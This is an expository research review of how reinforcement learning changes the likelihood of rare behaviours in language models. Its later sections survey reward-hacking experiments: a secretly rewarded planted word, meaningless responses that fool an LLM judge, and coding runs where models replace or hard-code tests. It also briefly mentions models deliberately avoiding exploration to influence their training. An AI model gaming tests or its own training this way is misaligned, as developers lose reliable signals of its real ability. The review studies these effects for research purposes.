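The model that knew both strategies learned to match them to the problems within about 40 steps of RL. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the share of forward-type problems to 75% or 90%, the share of forward reasoning changed with it. The model was still using backward reasoning wherever it helped, although someone who saw only the 90% run might have concluded that RL was eliminating it.

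RL also made the strategies more reliable. The backward-only model's accuracy on the problems that suit it rose from 39% to 96%. The single-strategy results can be used to estimate how much better choice of strategy and better execution each contribute. A model that chose between the two fine-tuned strategies at random would solve about 40% of the longer problems. Perfect choice without better execution would raise this to 68%, and better execution with random choice would raise it to about 54%. Together they would give 98%, close to the 95.7% that the team measured. Choice alone adds more than execution alone, and the two together add more than the sum of their separate effects.

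RL did not produce the missing strategy in any of these runs, and the forward-only model stayed at about 11% on the problems that required backward reasoning. RL taught the model to chain separate problems together only when the fine-tuning data included short chains, which the paper notes is in tension with an earlier study. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, so it shows only that RL can depend on the strategies a model starts with.

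### Why rare solutions fade without being penalized

Training on correct answers can make a correct answer less likely. With a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1, however, the optimal policy solves every problem at least as often as the reference model. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore attributes the loss to sampling and predicts that it mostly affects problems the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

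With groups of eight attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time has no success in 92% of its groups, and one it solves 5% of the time has none in 66%. These groups give no reward signal, so they can't counteract updates from other problems, which keep changing the shared weights and can make the rare solution less likely. The expected number of successes in a run is therefore important, and a count of this kind also predicts when a policy learns a rare action in a puzzle experiment. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* proves a related result in a simplified model of reasoning as a chain of easy and hard steps, where RL favors a few likely paths and forgets rare but crucial ones.

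Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds, and the losses appeared where the theory predicted. In another set of runs, Zhou replaced the usual GRPO update with a KL penalty toward the base model on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts had failed. Both pass@1 and pass@256 ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. This result supports the explanation better than the location of the losses, because the intervention changed only how training treated the problems at risk.

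The average success rate doesn't show how many problems are at risk. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a set of 500 problems, it might solve each problem 2% of the time. Then about 28% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Or it might solve 20 of the problems half the time and the rest never. Then only about 4% of groups would give any signal, all from the same 20 problems.

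Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a run of the second type. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 hard math problems that it solved about 2% of the time on average. Ordinary GRPO reinforced the few solutions the model already found and ended with a lower pass@k than the base model. Two other versions used what the paper calls enrichment, showing the model part of a solution as a hint while it produced its rollouts. Ordinary training was ahead for about the first 250 of 500 steps, but both enriched versions overtook it and ended with a higher pass@k than the base model.

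Hints change both how often the model samples an answer and how much training rewards it. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 1% without the hint and 10% with it, while another has 4% without and 2% with. Without a correction, the first gets an effective reward of 10 and the second 0.5, although both are correct. One of the two enriched versions reweighted the rollouts to undo this distortion. Its lead over ordinary GRPO was statistically significant in pass@k but not in pass@1. Access to new successes therefore seems to have prevented the collapse even when training did not overweight them.

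### Runs that reach further

The most disputed question is whether RL can extend what a model can solve without rollouts enriched with information the model did not produce itself. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer while controlling entropy. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. It explained the earlier results by suggesting that those runs may have covered only one domain, such as math, and stopped before real exploration began. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported higher pass@k than the base model up to $k=1{,}024$, with a lasting gap on programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

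Longer training can't be the whole answer, because the losses grew with every checkpoint in the run by Yue and colleagues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite order when they applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the two phases discovery and sharpening. They also raised the limit on response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the first stage of RL and later switched to harder problems, so these changes may have contributed as much to the widening as the model's size did. The order probably depends on the training recipe.

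The largest measured gain came from a method that used a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three math benchmarks, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation from a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve, so the gain can't be credited to RL alone. But the teacher supplied solutions to very few problems, and the improvement extended to problems outside the training set.

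These gains show that the trained model solved problems that the starting model did not solve in the same number of attempts, but they don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing in all 256 samples. If RL raises its success rate to 10%, the problem will usually count as newly solved at pass@256, even though the base model could already solve it.

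## A puzzle in which a rare action is learned everywhere or nowhere

With an ordinary pre-trained model, researchers can only estimate how likely a rare behavior was before RL. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing all of their models' pre-training data. They chose how often the data showed a useful but rare action, computed the action's exact probability in each base model, and ran RL to see whether the models learned it.

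### The key, the hammer and the best moment to switch

The models play short text games. One to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer next to a locked chest. In a normal game, the usual tool (here the key) works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player can't tell bad luck from a changed game. Leaving the room within a step limit earns a reward of 1.

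Let $\nu$ be the probability that the lock has changed before anyone tries the key. A changed lock always produces $k$ failures in a row, and a normal one does so with probability $0.2^k$. After $k$ failures, the probability that the lock has changed is therefore

$$b(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

For a rule that changes 5% of the time, this belief rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

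If the player has time for one last attempt, the key wins with probability $0.8(1-b)$ and the hammer with probability $b$, so the hammer is better once $b$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44. After one failure, the key would win 63% of the time and the hammer 21%. After two failures, the key would win 35% of the time and the hammer 57%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

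Each pre-training corpus contained 9 million games played by a scripted Bayesian player. This player switches with a probability equal to its belief, so after two failures it takes the hammer 57% of the time. This is a reasonable hedge, but on a last attempt after two failures the player wins 47% of the time, compared with 57% for always taking the hammer. RL can therefore improve even a model that copies the player perfectly.

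### Common switches and rare ones

The team trained language models with 10.7 million parameters on these games, and the models hedged almost exactly as the player did. The team then trained them with GRPO, using no KL penalty and not dividing advantages by the standard deviation. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer.

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Better tool | Before RL | After RL |
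|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

RL made the models more likely to use the key where it was the better tool and less likely to use it where it wasn't, even though the key earns most of the rewards. On new problems, RL closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy.

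The team made switching rare by having a second scripted player generate most of the games. This player keeps using the key until it has failed four times, which is too late to earn a reward in the RL games. The team tried seven levels of rarity. Among decisions made after two failures, the switch appears in 1 of 23 in the corpus where it is most common and 1 of 23,000 in the corpus where it is rarest. At each level, the team ran RL on ten base models with group sizes of 4, 16 and 64, keeping the total at 102,400 rollouts.

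When the switch was most common in the corpus, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

This loss follows from how GRPO compares attempts within a group. In a changed game, if no attempt uses the hammer, every attempt fails and the group gives no signal. Normal games still produce groups with both successes and failures, because the key is the right tool but sometimes fails by chance. If the model almost never tries the hammer, nearly all of the usable feedback therefore comes from normal games, where the hammer is wrong.

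### All nine rules or none

The test covered nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rises by more than 5 percentage points and by more than the measurement noise. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some but not all.

The 90 runs at the three rarest levels inflate the number of runs that learned no rule. If all of them learned nothing, the split among the other 120 is still sharp, since 48 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some but not all. Luck also mattered near the boundary, where the same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another.

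In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The three-action model can't produce this because its logits are separate. The language model seems to have learned a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. The team suggests that a success on any rule strengthens the same mechanism, but has not looked inside the models to check.

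The design of the puzzle makes such sharing likely, since one scripted player handles every obstacle in a game and all the rules have the same structure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports much less sharing in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on physics problems. The model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a success on that problem. On new problems, the model more often finished within its token limit, but its finished answers were no more reliable.

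### Counting successful groups

What best predicts whether a run will take off, meaning that it learns more than half of the rules, is the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with the rare action. Let $q_i$ be the base model's probability of switching in time and winning in a single attempt at problem $i$. If groups have $N$ attempts and each problem appears $r$ times, the expected number of successful groups is

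$$D = \sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

The team fitted this curve to 400 runs:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10} D}\right)$$

It gives a 10% chance of taking off with about 10 successful groups, even odds with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

Suppose that 5% of problems call for the switch and that each attempt at one of them has a 2% chance of switching and winning. A run of 102,400 attempts then contains about 102 wins with the hammer, however the attempts are grouped. The number of successful groups still varies a great deal:

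| Attempts per group | Problems | Problems that call for the switch | Expected successful groups | Chance of taking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

With groups of 256, almost every problem that calls for the switch yields a win, but there are only 20 such problems, and about 80% of the wins come in a group that already had one. The real runs followed the same pattern. At the most common level, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

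Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to all 10. This took eight times as many attempts, but a count of distinct problems would have predicted less than one take-off. The team also tried using fewer problems more often while keeping the number of groups fixed. Six of 10 runs took off when each problem was shown once or 4 times, 8 when it was shown 8 times, and all 10 when it was shown 32 or 64 times. The formula predicts about 6 in every case. It uses the base model's chance of success, but that chance grows as the model practices a problem.

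It is less clear why groups should matter more than wins. The team's explanation is that a second win in the same group adds little because the group's update already favors the hammer. But averaged over sampling, this version of GRPO follows the exact gradient multiplied by $1-1/N$, which is 0.75 for groups of 4 and 0.996 for groups of 256. For the same number of attempts, larger groups should therefore push slightly harder toward the hammer on average. The difference must come from how that push is spread over training. With groups of 256, each step covers only two problems, so the push is concentrated in a few large updates.

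The optimizer might then waste much of each burst, but the count of successful groups also worked best when the team removed gradient clipping and when it replaced the AdamW optimizer with plain gradient descent. Under each of the twelve changes the team made to the recipe, this count worked better than the counts of attempts and of distinct problems, although the threshold changed. Plain gradient descent or a lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many.

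Larger groups sometimes work better. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that the best group size grew with the total number of rollouts before leveling off. It leveled off at 512 in one series on easy math problems, and sooner on hard ones. They attribute the benefit of large groups to interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. Larger groups spread progress more evenly and left fewer of the hard problems unsolved. The puzzle probably has little interference because success on one rule helps with the others, so the advantage of small groups there may not carry over to more varied training.

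### Giving failed runs more time

The switch that none of the 90 runs learned needed a larger budget. At the level of 1 in 232 decisions, the team gave 20 new runs four or eight times as many rollouts, and 15 of them learned it. The fitted curve predicts 15.1, but these runs were probably among the 400 used to fit it, which would make the match less impressive. The curve also predicts that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned, which the team did not test.

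The team also continued 30 failed runs for another 1,400 steps, seven times their original length, and 21 of them learned the switch. Among runs of that length started from the base model, 9 of 10 learned it, a difference small enough to be chance. Spending 1,600 steps on one long run worked better than splitting them into eight fresh starts, with 9 of 10 seeds learning the switch compared with 3 of 10.

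An early drop in the probability of a winning switch also didn't reliably predict how a run would turn out. In ten runs that used each problem only once, this probability on separate test problems had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value after 100 steps, but it later rose sharply in six of them.

In the terms used for lock-in, the first 102,400 rollouts left the switch suppressed. It was unreachable within that budget but reachable with four to eight times as many rollouts, and nothing suggests that RL had erased it. Recovery is easier in this puzzle, though, because the hammer earns more than the key when the choice between them matters. As in the three-action model, a longer run could help recover a reward hack that earns more than its rivals, but not a safer behavior that only ties with them.

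The largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters, and its language had 108 tokens. The figure of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and recipe, and the team's fit across recipes did not predict results at lower learning rates or new model sizes. The team also tried the game on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model but could not run RL on it, because it won only 60% of normal games, mostly due to invalid actions. The figure also depends on the model sampling in training as it did before. A capable model might deliberately avoid exploring to influence how training changes it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines this risk.

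### What theory says about rare responses

A theoretical result explains why more sampling is hard to avoid. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a base model covers good responses with the coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty. If the best policy gives a certain answer 50% of the time and the base model gives it 0.01% of the time, $C$ is at least 5,000. $C$ is roughly the number of responses you would have to sample from the base model to get a high reward by chance.

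They prove that, in the worst case, a learner must either score a sizable share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner can keep sampling the base model until the response appears, which takes many samples, or it can search through exponentially many policies that might make the response likelier.

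The bound applies to the number of samples, but the number of rewards can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses but uses a score only when a response is informative. This would help when each score requires a person or a slow experiment. It would help less in the puzzle, where scoring a response takes almost no effort.

The theory covers a simplified model, similar to a network in which only the last layer can change. The proof also uses only one prompt, so it doesn't cover the transfer between problems that let the puzzle models learn a switch for a rule on which they had never tried it.

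A lower pre-training loss doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph problem and found that as the models' fit to the training data kept improving, their coverage of rare good responses sometimes got worse. They prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a user draws many answers and keeps the best one. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

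### Changing the starting probability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found a similar threshold in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, another experiment with controlled pre-training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems told as stories. They varied how much of the pre-training data used one type of story, and included only the simplest problems of that type. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, RL failed to teach the models to solve problems with that type of story, even though half of the RL problems used it. At 1%, RL succeeded on such problems with up to 20 operations.

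Researchers can't choose the pre-training data for a model that others have already trained, but they can change a behavior's probability just before RL. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using a line from the film *Forrest Gump*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, then ran RL with a reward for producing it. The table gives the probability of the line before and after RL.

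| Model | Unmodified | Raised first | Lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The comparison within each row is the strongest evidence, because the model stays the same and only its starting probability changes. Qwen3-8B went from complete failure to complete success. The zeros come from 10,000 samples, so the true probabilities could have been as high as 0.03%.

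Clay and colleagues repeated the test with one competition math problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unmodified model solved it in 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%) before RL and 13 of 128 (10%) after, while a copy fine-tuned on the correct answer rose from 27% to 86%. The unmodified model started with a slightly higher success rate than Qwen2-7B had on the film line, yet Qwen2-7B later became nearly perfect. The starting probability therefore matters a great deal but does not determine the outcome alone.

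The unmodified math model's success rate after RL rose to 92% when another language model graded each attempt and gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. For the film line, a reward based on how closely the output matched the target raised Qwen3-1.7B's final rate from 10% to 49%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviors that have almost no probability in the base model. Their results support this for behaviors that start with a probability of around 0.5% or more. No model that started at a measured 0% learned the target behavior, even with the more detailed reward. The math model fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never gave that answer. The grader gave a reward of exactly 0.6 for completing all five steps, and also for a common wrong answer, 118 instead of 117, so the model could earn most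 of the reward without the correct answer.

In these runs, fine-tuning against a behavior made it unreachable with either reward. Clay and colleagues did not check whether other prompts or a little retraining would bring it back, so the results do not show that it was erased.

Adding easier problems to the training data can help when changing the reward does not. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, and its success rate stayed at zero under four RL methods, including methods that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. When half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the harder task too, using ordinary RL. Even a model trained only on the smaller graphs solved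 about 65% of the large ones.

The easier problems had to require the same skill as the large graphs. On graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess, and on graphs with very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit worked on the large graphs, and the model's success rate there did not improve.

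## A planted word and how fast a rare exploit spreads

In the puzzle, a rare action often stayed rare because a common one kept earning reward. An exploit can spread more easily if its reward is added to whatever the model earns for its other behavior. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, in which the company secretly rewarded a language model for using an arbitrary word.

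### A reward in two parts

The model was Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. In most runs it wrote short texts that had to meet a list of requirements. A text on the benefits of exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, contain no commas and use "energy" at least twice. A program checked each requirement, and in the standard setup the visible reward $v$ was the average score on these checks. The hidden reward $h$ was 1 if the text contained a planted word, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. The model trained on a weighted sum:

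$$r = (1-w)\,v + w\,h$$

The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. The company doesn't give the weight $w$ it used, but if it was 0.2, a text with a visible score of 0.8 would earn 0.64 without the word and 0.84 with it. A worse text, with a visible score of 0.6, would earn 0.68 with the word, so including the word can raise the total reward even if it makes the text somewhat worse at the task.

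A planted word is either in the text or not, whereas most real exploits require someone to judge whether the model cheated. Researchers can therefore measure how common the word is before training, count every later appearance and see exactly when it passes 50%. Each run had 100 steps of 128 rollouts, or 12,800 in all. One run took half an hour and cost 64 cents.

### How long rare words took

Prime Intellect varied the starting frequency by rewarding a different word in each run. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest and included no requirements to check.

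| Word | Starting frequency | Appearances expected in the first step | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The times for "forgotten" and "midnight" both fit steady exponential growth, with the odds of the word rising by about 25% per step. At that pace, "ocean" and "copper" would have needed around 25 steps, but they took about 20 steps longer. "Tuesday" would have needed fewer than 30 and took over 70 steps longer. The rarest words were probably delayed because they were missing from most early batches. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps.

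Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above 1% and flatter below it. The log-linear part is based on two words, since "whisper" started above 50%. Below 1%, the table mostly shows the relationship getting steeper. Each halving of the frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday".

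The starting frequencies of the rarest words are also uncertain. The reported figures match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories. If the company sampled 640 stories, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9% (at 95% confidence), and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain too.

Rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "river" 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect suggests this happened because a weekday fits an adventure story better than a fairy tale. Training therefore made one kind of story less common, even though the reward never scored story type. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper-colored leaves", had almost no such side effects.

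### The takeoff

Prime Intellect divides the spread of "silver" into three phases. In the baseline phase, the word almost never appears. In the fast ramp, its share climbs from near zero to about half over roughly 20 steps. At liftoff, its share passes 50% and stays above it.

RL learns from differences in reward within a group of texts. If a word appears with probability $p$, the variance of the hidden reward is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when 1% of texts contain the word, 0.09 at 10%, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 again at 99%. RL therefore has few contrasting texts to learn from at the start, when the word is rare, and again at the end, when almost every text contains it.

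In every run that took off, the variance within groups peaked within two steps of liftoff, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. This timing is nearly inevitable, because Prime Intellect defines liftoff as the point where the share of texts with the word passes 50%, and any share in that range gives at least about 90% of the maximum variance. The peak comes too late to be an early warning, since about half of the outputs already contain the word.

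A high peak in within-group variance means that many groups contained texts both with and without "silver". If half of the prompts always produced the word and the other half never did, the overall share would be 50%, but the variance within each group would be zero.

### When the visible task is too easy or too hard

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed how it scored the visible task.

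| Visible reward | Its level during training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text passes every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The company attributes this to competing gradients. When the model can still improve at the visible task, differences in the visible score drive most of each update. When the task is unreachable or already solved, all rollouts get nearly the same visible score, so the hidden word is the main difference left between them.

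GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce this effect. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 and one rollout in a group of eight contains the word. If all eight visible scores are equal, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, and a smaller $w$ would not change this. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the word, the word adds only about 1.0 to the rollout's advantage. Prime Intellect doesn't say whether its algorithm divides this way. Without the division, the word would add the same amount in both cases, and something else would have to cause the competition, perhaps an optimizer that rescales gradients.

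The evidence for this explanation is limited because the company reports no repeat runs. The three runs with a flat visible reward should have taken a similar number of steps, but they took between 38 and 51. That spread is wider than the gap between the slowest of them and the run that averaged all the checks. Only the seven-check run clearly differs from the rest. Its visible score improved less than the score in the run with all the checks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that room for improvement holds back the exploit. All five runs passed 50%, so moderate difficulty delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

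Prime Intellect also added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, and found that this encouraged the exploit. It argues that the rule made it harder for the model to improve at the visible task. The rule may also have been too weak to deter the model from using the word. If ten checks count equally, breaking one lowers the reward by at most $(1-w)/10$, which is less than the $w$ gained by using the word whenever $w$ is above 9%.

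An instruction not to write about metals also backfired. "Silver" took off at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and at step 66 without it. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce related words. If so, this is another effect of starting frequency.

### Whether any exploit is too rare

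Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have no "rarity floor", and that rare ones emerge slowly but are not impossible. Its evidence comes from short training runs on one small model, using a handful of words that it picked by trial and error. It also sells RL training, and the post offers free credits for similar experiments, so it benefits if readers believe that cheap runs can reveal a lot. It has released the training environment, so others can check the results.

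Every word in the table also seems to have appeared at least once before training. A word with a probability of one in a million would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in 12,800 rollouts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound for a simplified model with one correct and one incorrect response. If the correct response starts with probability $p_0$ and groups have $b$ rollouts, GRPO needs at least $1/(bp_0)$ groups on average to make any improvement. With groups of eight, that is 80 groups at the starting frequency of "Tuesday" and 125,000 at one in a million. A model can therefore fail to learn a rare exploit within a realistic number of rollouts, even if it would learn it eventually in theory.

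Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested rarity more thoroughly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept a meaningless response, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 types of response like these, the team computed its exposure before training:

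$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of acceptance}$$

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits in each step. With $N$ = 256 responses per step, a phrase that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

The untrained model almost never produced these responses, so the team first fine-tuned it on data containing varying amounts of them. An exploit took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took off in only six. The time to takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure.

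In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below about 1.9 took off within 300 steps. Without the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses were of these types, so their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 19. The three runs without planted phrases showed no exploitation.

This cutoff isn't universal. "Ocean" had an exposure of only 0.6 and took off in 44 steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, which may explain part of the difference, although learning rates are hard to compare across setups.

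Exploits that need several correct steps can be harder to find than a single word. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic problem and let them rewrite the file that tested the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone. The team then fine-tuned the other six on data in which 1.2% of examples showed cheating. Several began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, but Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

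Even the starting frequency of such exploits is hard to measure. Another EleutherAI study, which used fine-tuning instead of RL, found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint. Four types of exploit did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later, though the model eventually used them often. Knowing the starting frequency may also not be enough to predict when an exploit will emerge. In the coding runs in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset.

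### Extra reward and rival answers

The exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied spread only on hard problems, which the model had solved about 17% of the time before training, and not on easy ones, which it had solved 76% of the time. This fits Prime Intellect's fastest run, in which the model could not solve the visible task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in finished models, most of which cheated more often at harder versions of Wordle and two other puzzles. But "silver" also spread when the model had already solved the visible task.

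The difference probably lies in how the exploits earn reward. A phrase that fools a judge replaces a real answer and earns 1, the same as a correct answer. If nearly all real answers are correct, the phrase gives almost no advantage. The planted word goes into an answer and raises that answer's reward even when the visible score is perfect.

The same distinction helps explain why the planted words spread while the hammer in the puzzle became rarer. At 1 of 232 decisions after two failures (0.43%), the hammer looked about as common as "ocean", but it earned a reward only in the few games where the rule had changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predicted that about half of the runs would learn it with four times the budget, which implies only about nine successful groups in a run of the original length. Even at its starting frequency, "ocean" would have earned about 26 rewards in the 44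 steps it needed.

The two behaviors also differ in what happens when a group contains no example of the rare behavior. In the forest-story runs, texts without "silver" all earned the same reward, so a group without the word gave no signal that could lower its probability. In the runs with requirements, such groups did change the policy, but the number of commas or sentences in a text has little to do with whether it mentions silver. In the puzzle, the key kept earning rewards in groups without the hammer. This made the hammer less likely, because a player who uses the key for the last attempt can't also use the hammer. Lochab and colleagues describe the same pressure on rare correct answers.

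Prime Intellect's claim is therefore most convincing for exploits that can be added to almost any answer, such as flattery that a reward model happens to score highly. It is less convincing for exploits that replace the usual way of doing the task, especially when the usual way already works.

Exploits can also replace one another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two phrases. The model produced one about four to six times as often as the other, but the judge accepted the rarer one more readily. The more common phrase spread first in all four runs. In three, the rarer phrase had replaced it by step 300, although the rarer phrase's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. In the fourth, the rarer phrase had disappeared from the model's outputs, and the more common one kept its lead.

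## Coding runs with a loophole in the tests

A planted word can be added to any answer, but in programming tasks an exploit usually replaces an honest solution. Deng and colleagues collected 325 RL runs, with about 19.3 million rollouts, on programming problems whose tests a model could pass dishonestly. They wanted to know whether a developer can predict, before starting a run, when hacking will take over.

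### The reward and the labels

The runs used GRPO, usually with a weak KL penalty, to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. A standard step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. The problems were medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website. In 305 of the runs, the model could substitute its own tests for the real ones. In the other 20, a weaker check ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so a program could pass by hard-coding their answers.

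The reward was

$$r = 0.5\,c + 3\,s$$

where $c$ is 1 if the program compiles and $s$ is 1 if it passes either the real tests or the check with the loophole. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. As with the phrases that fooled a judge, hacking therefore pays extra only on problems the model can't reliably solve.

GRPO magnifies this difference. When every program in a group of 16 compiles, a single hack among 15 failures gets an advantage of about 3.9, as any lone success would. If the group instead contains the hack, eight honest solutions and seven failures, the hack and each honest solution get only about 0.9.

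Deng and colleagues labeled each rollout as correct, hacking or other. For the first loophole, they counted even a working program as a hack if the model supplied tests weaker than the real ones. For the second, they counted a program as a hack only if it passed every printed example and none of the hidden tests, so a partly correct program was labeled "other". They defined hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. If a run never reached that level, they recorded its last step as the onset.

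Under these rules, a model that always solved the problem but also always weakened the tests would count as hacking 100% of the time. For the first loophole, onset therefore marks when tampering spreads, which may happen before the model loses any ability to solve problems honestly.

### What moves the onset

An exploit can start out very rare and still take over quickly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the same test-replacement loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts. That is an exposure of at most 0.23 per step, or about one rollout every four or five steps, far below the roughly 1.9 that the judge-fooling phrases of Lyu and colleagues needed. Hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without countermeasures.

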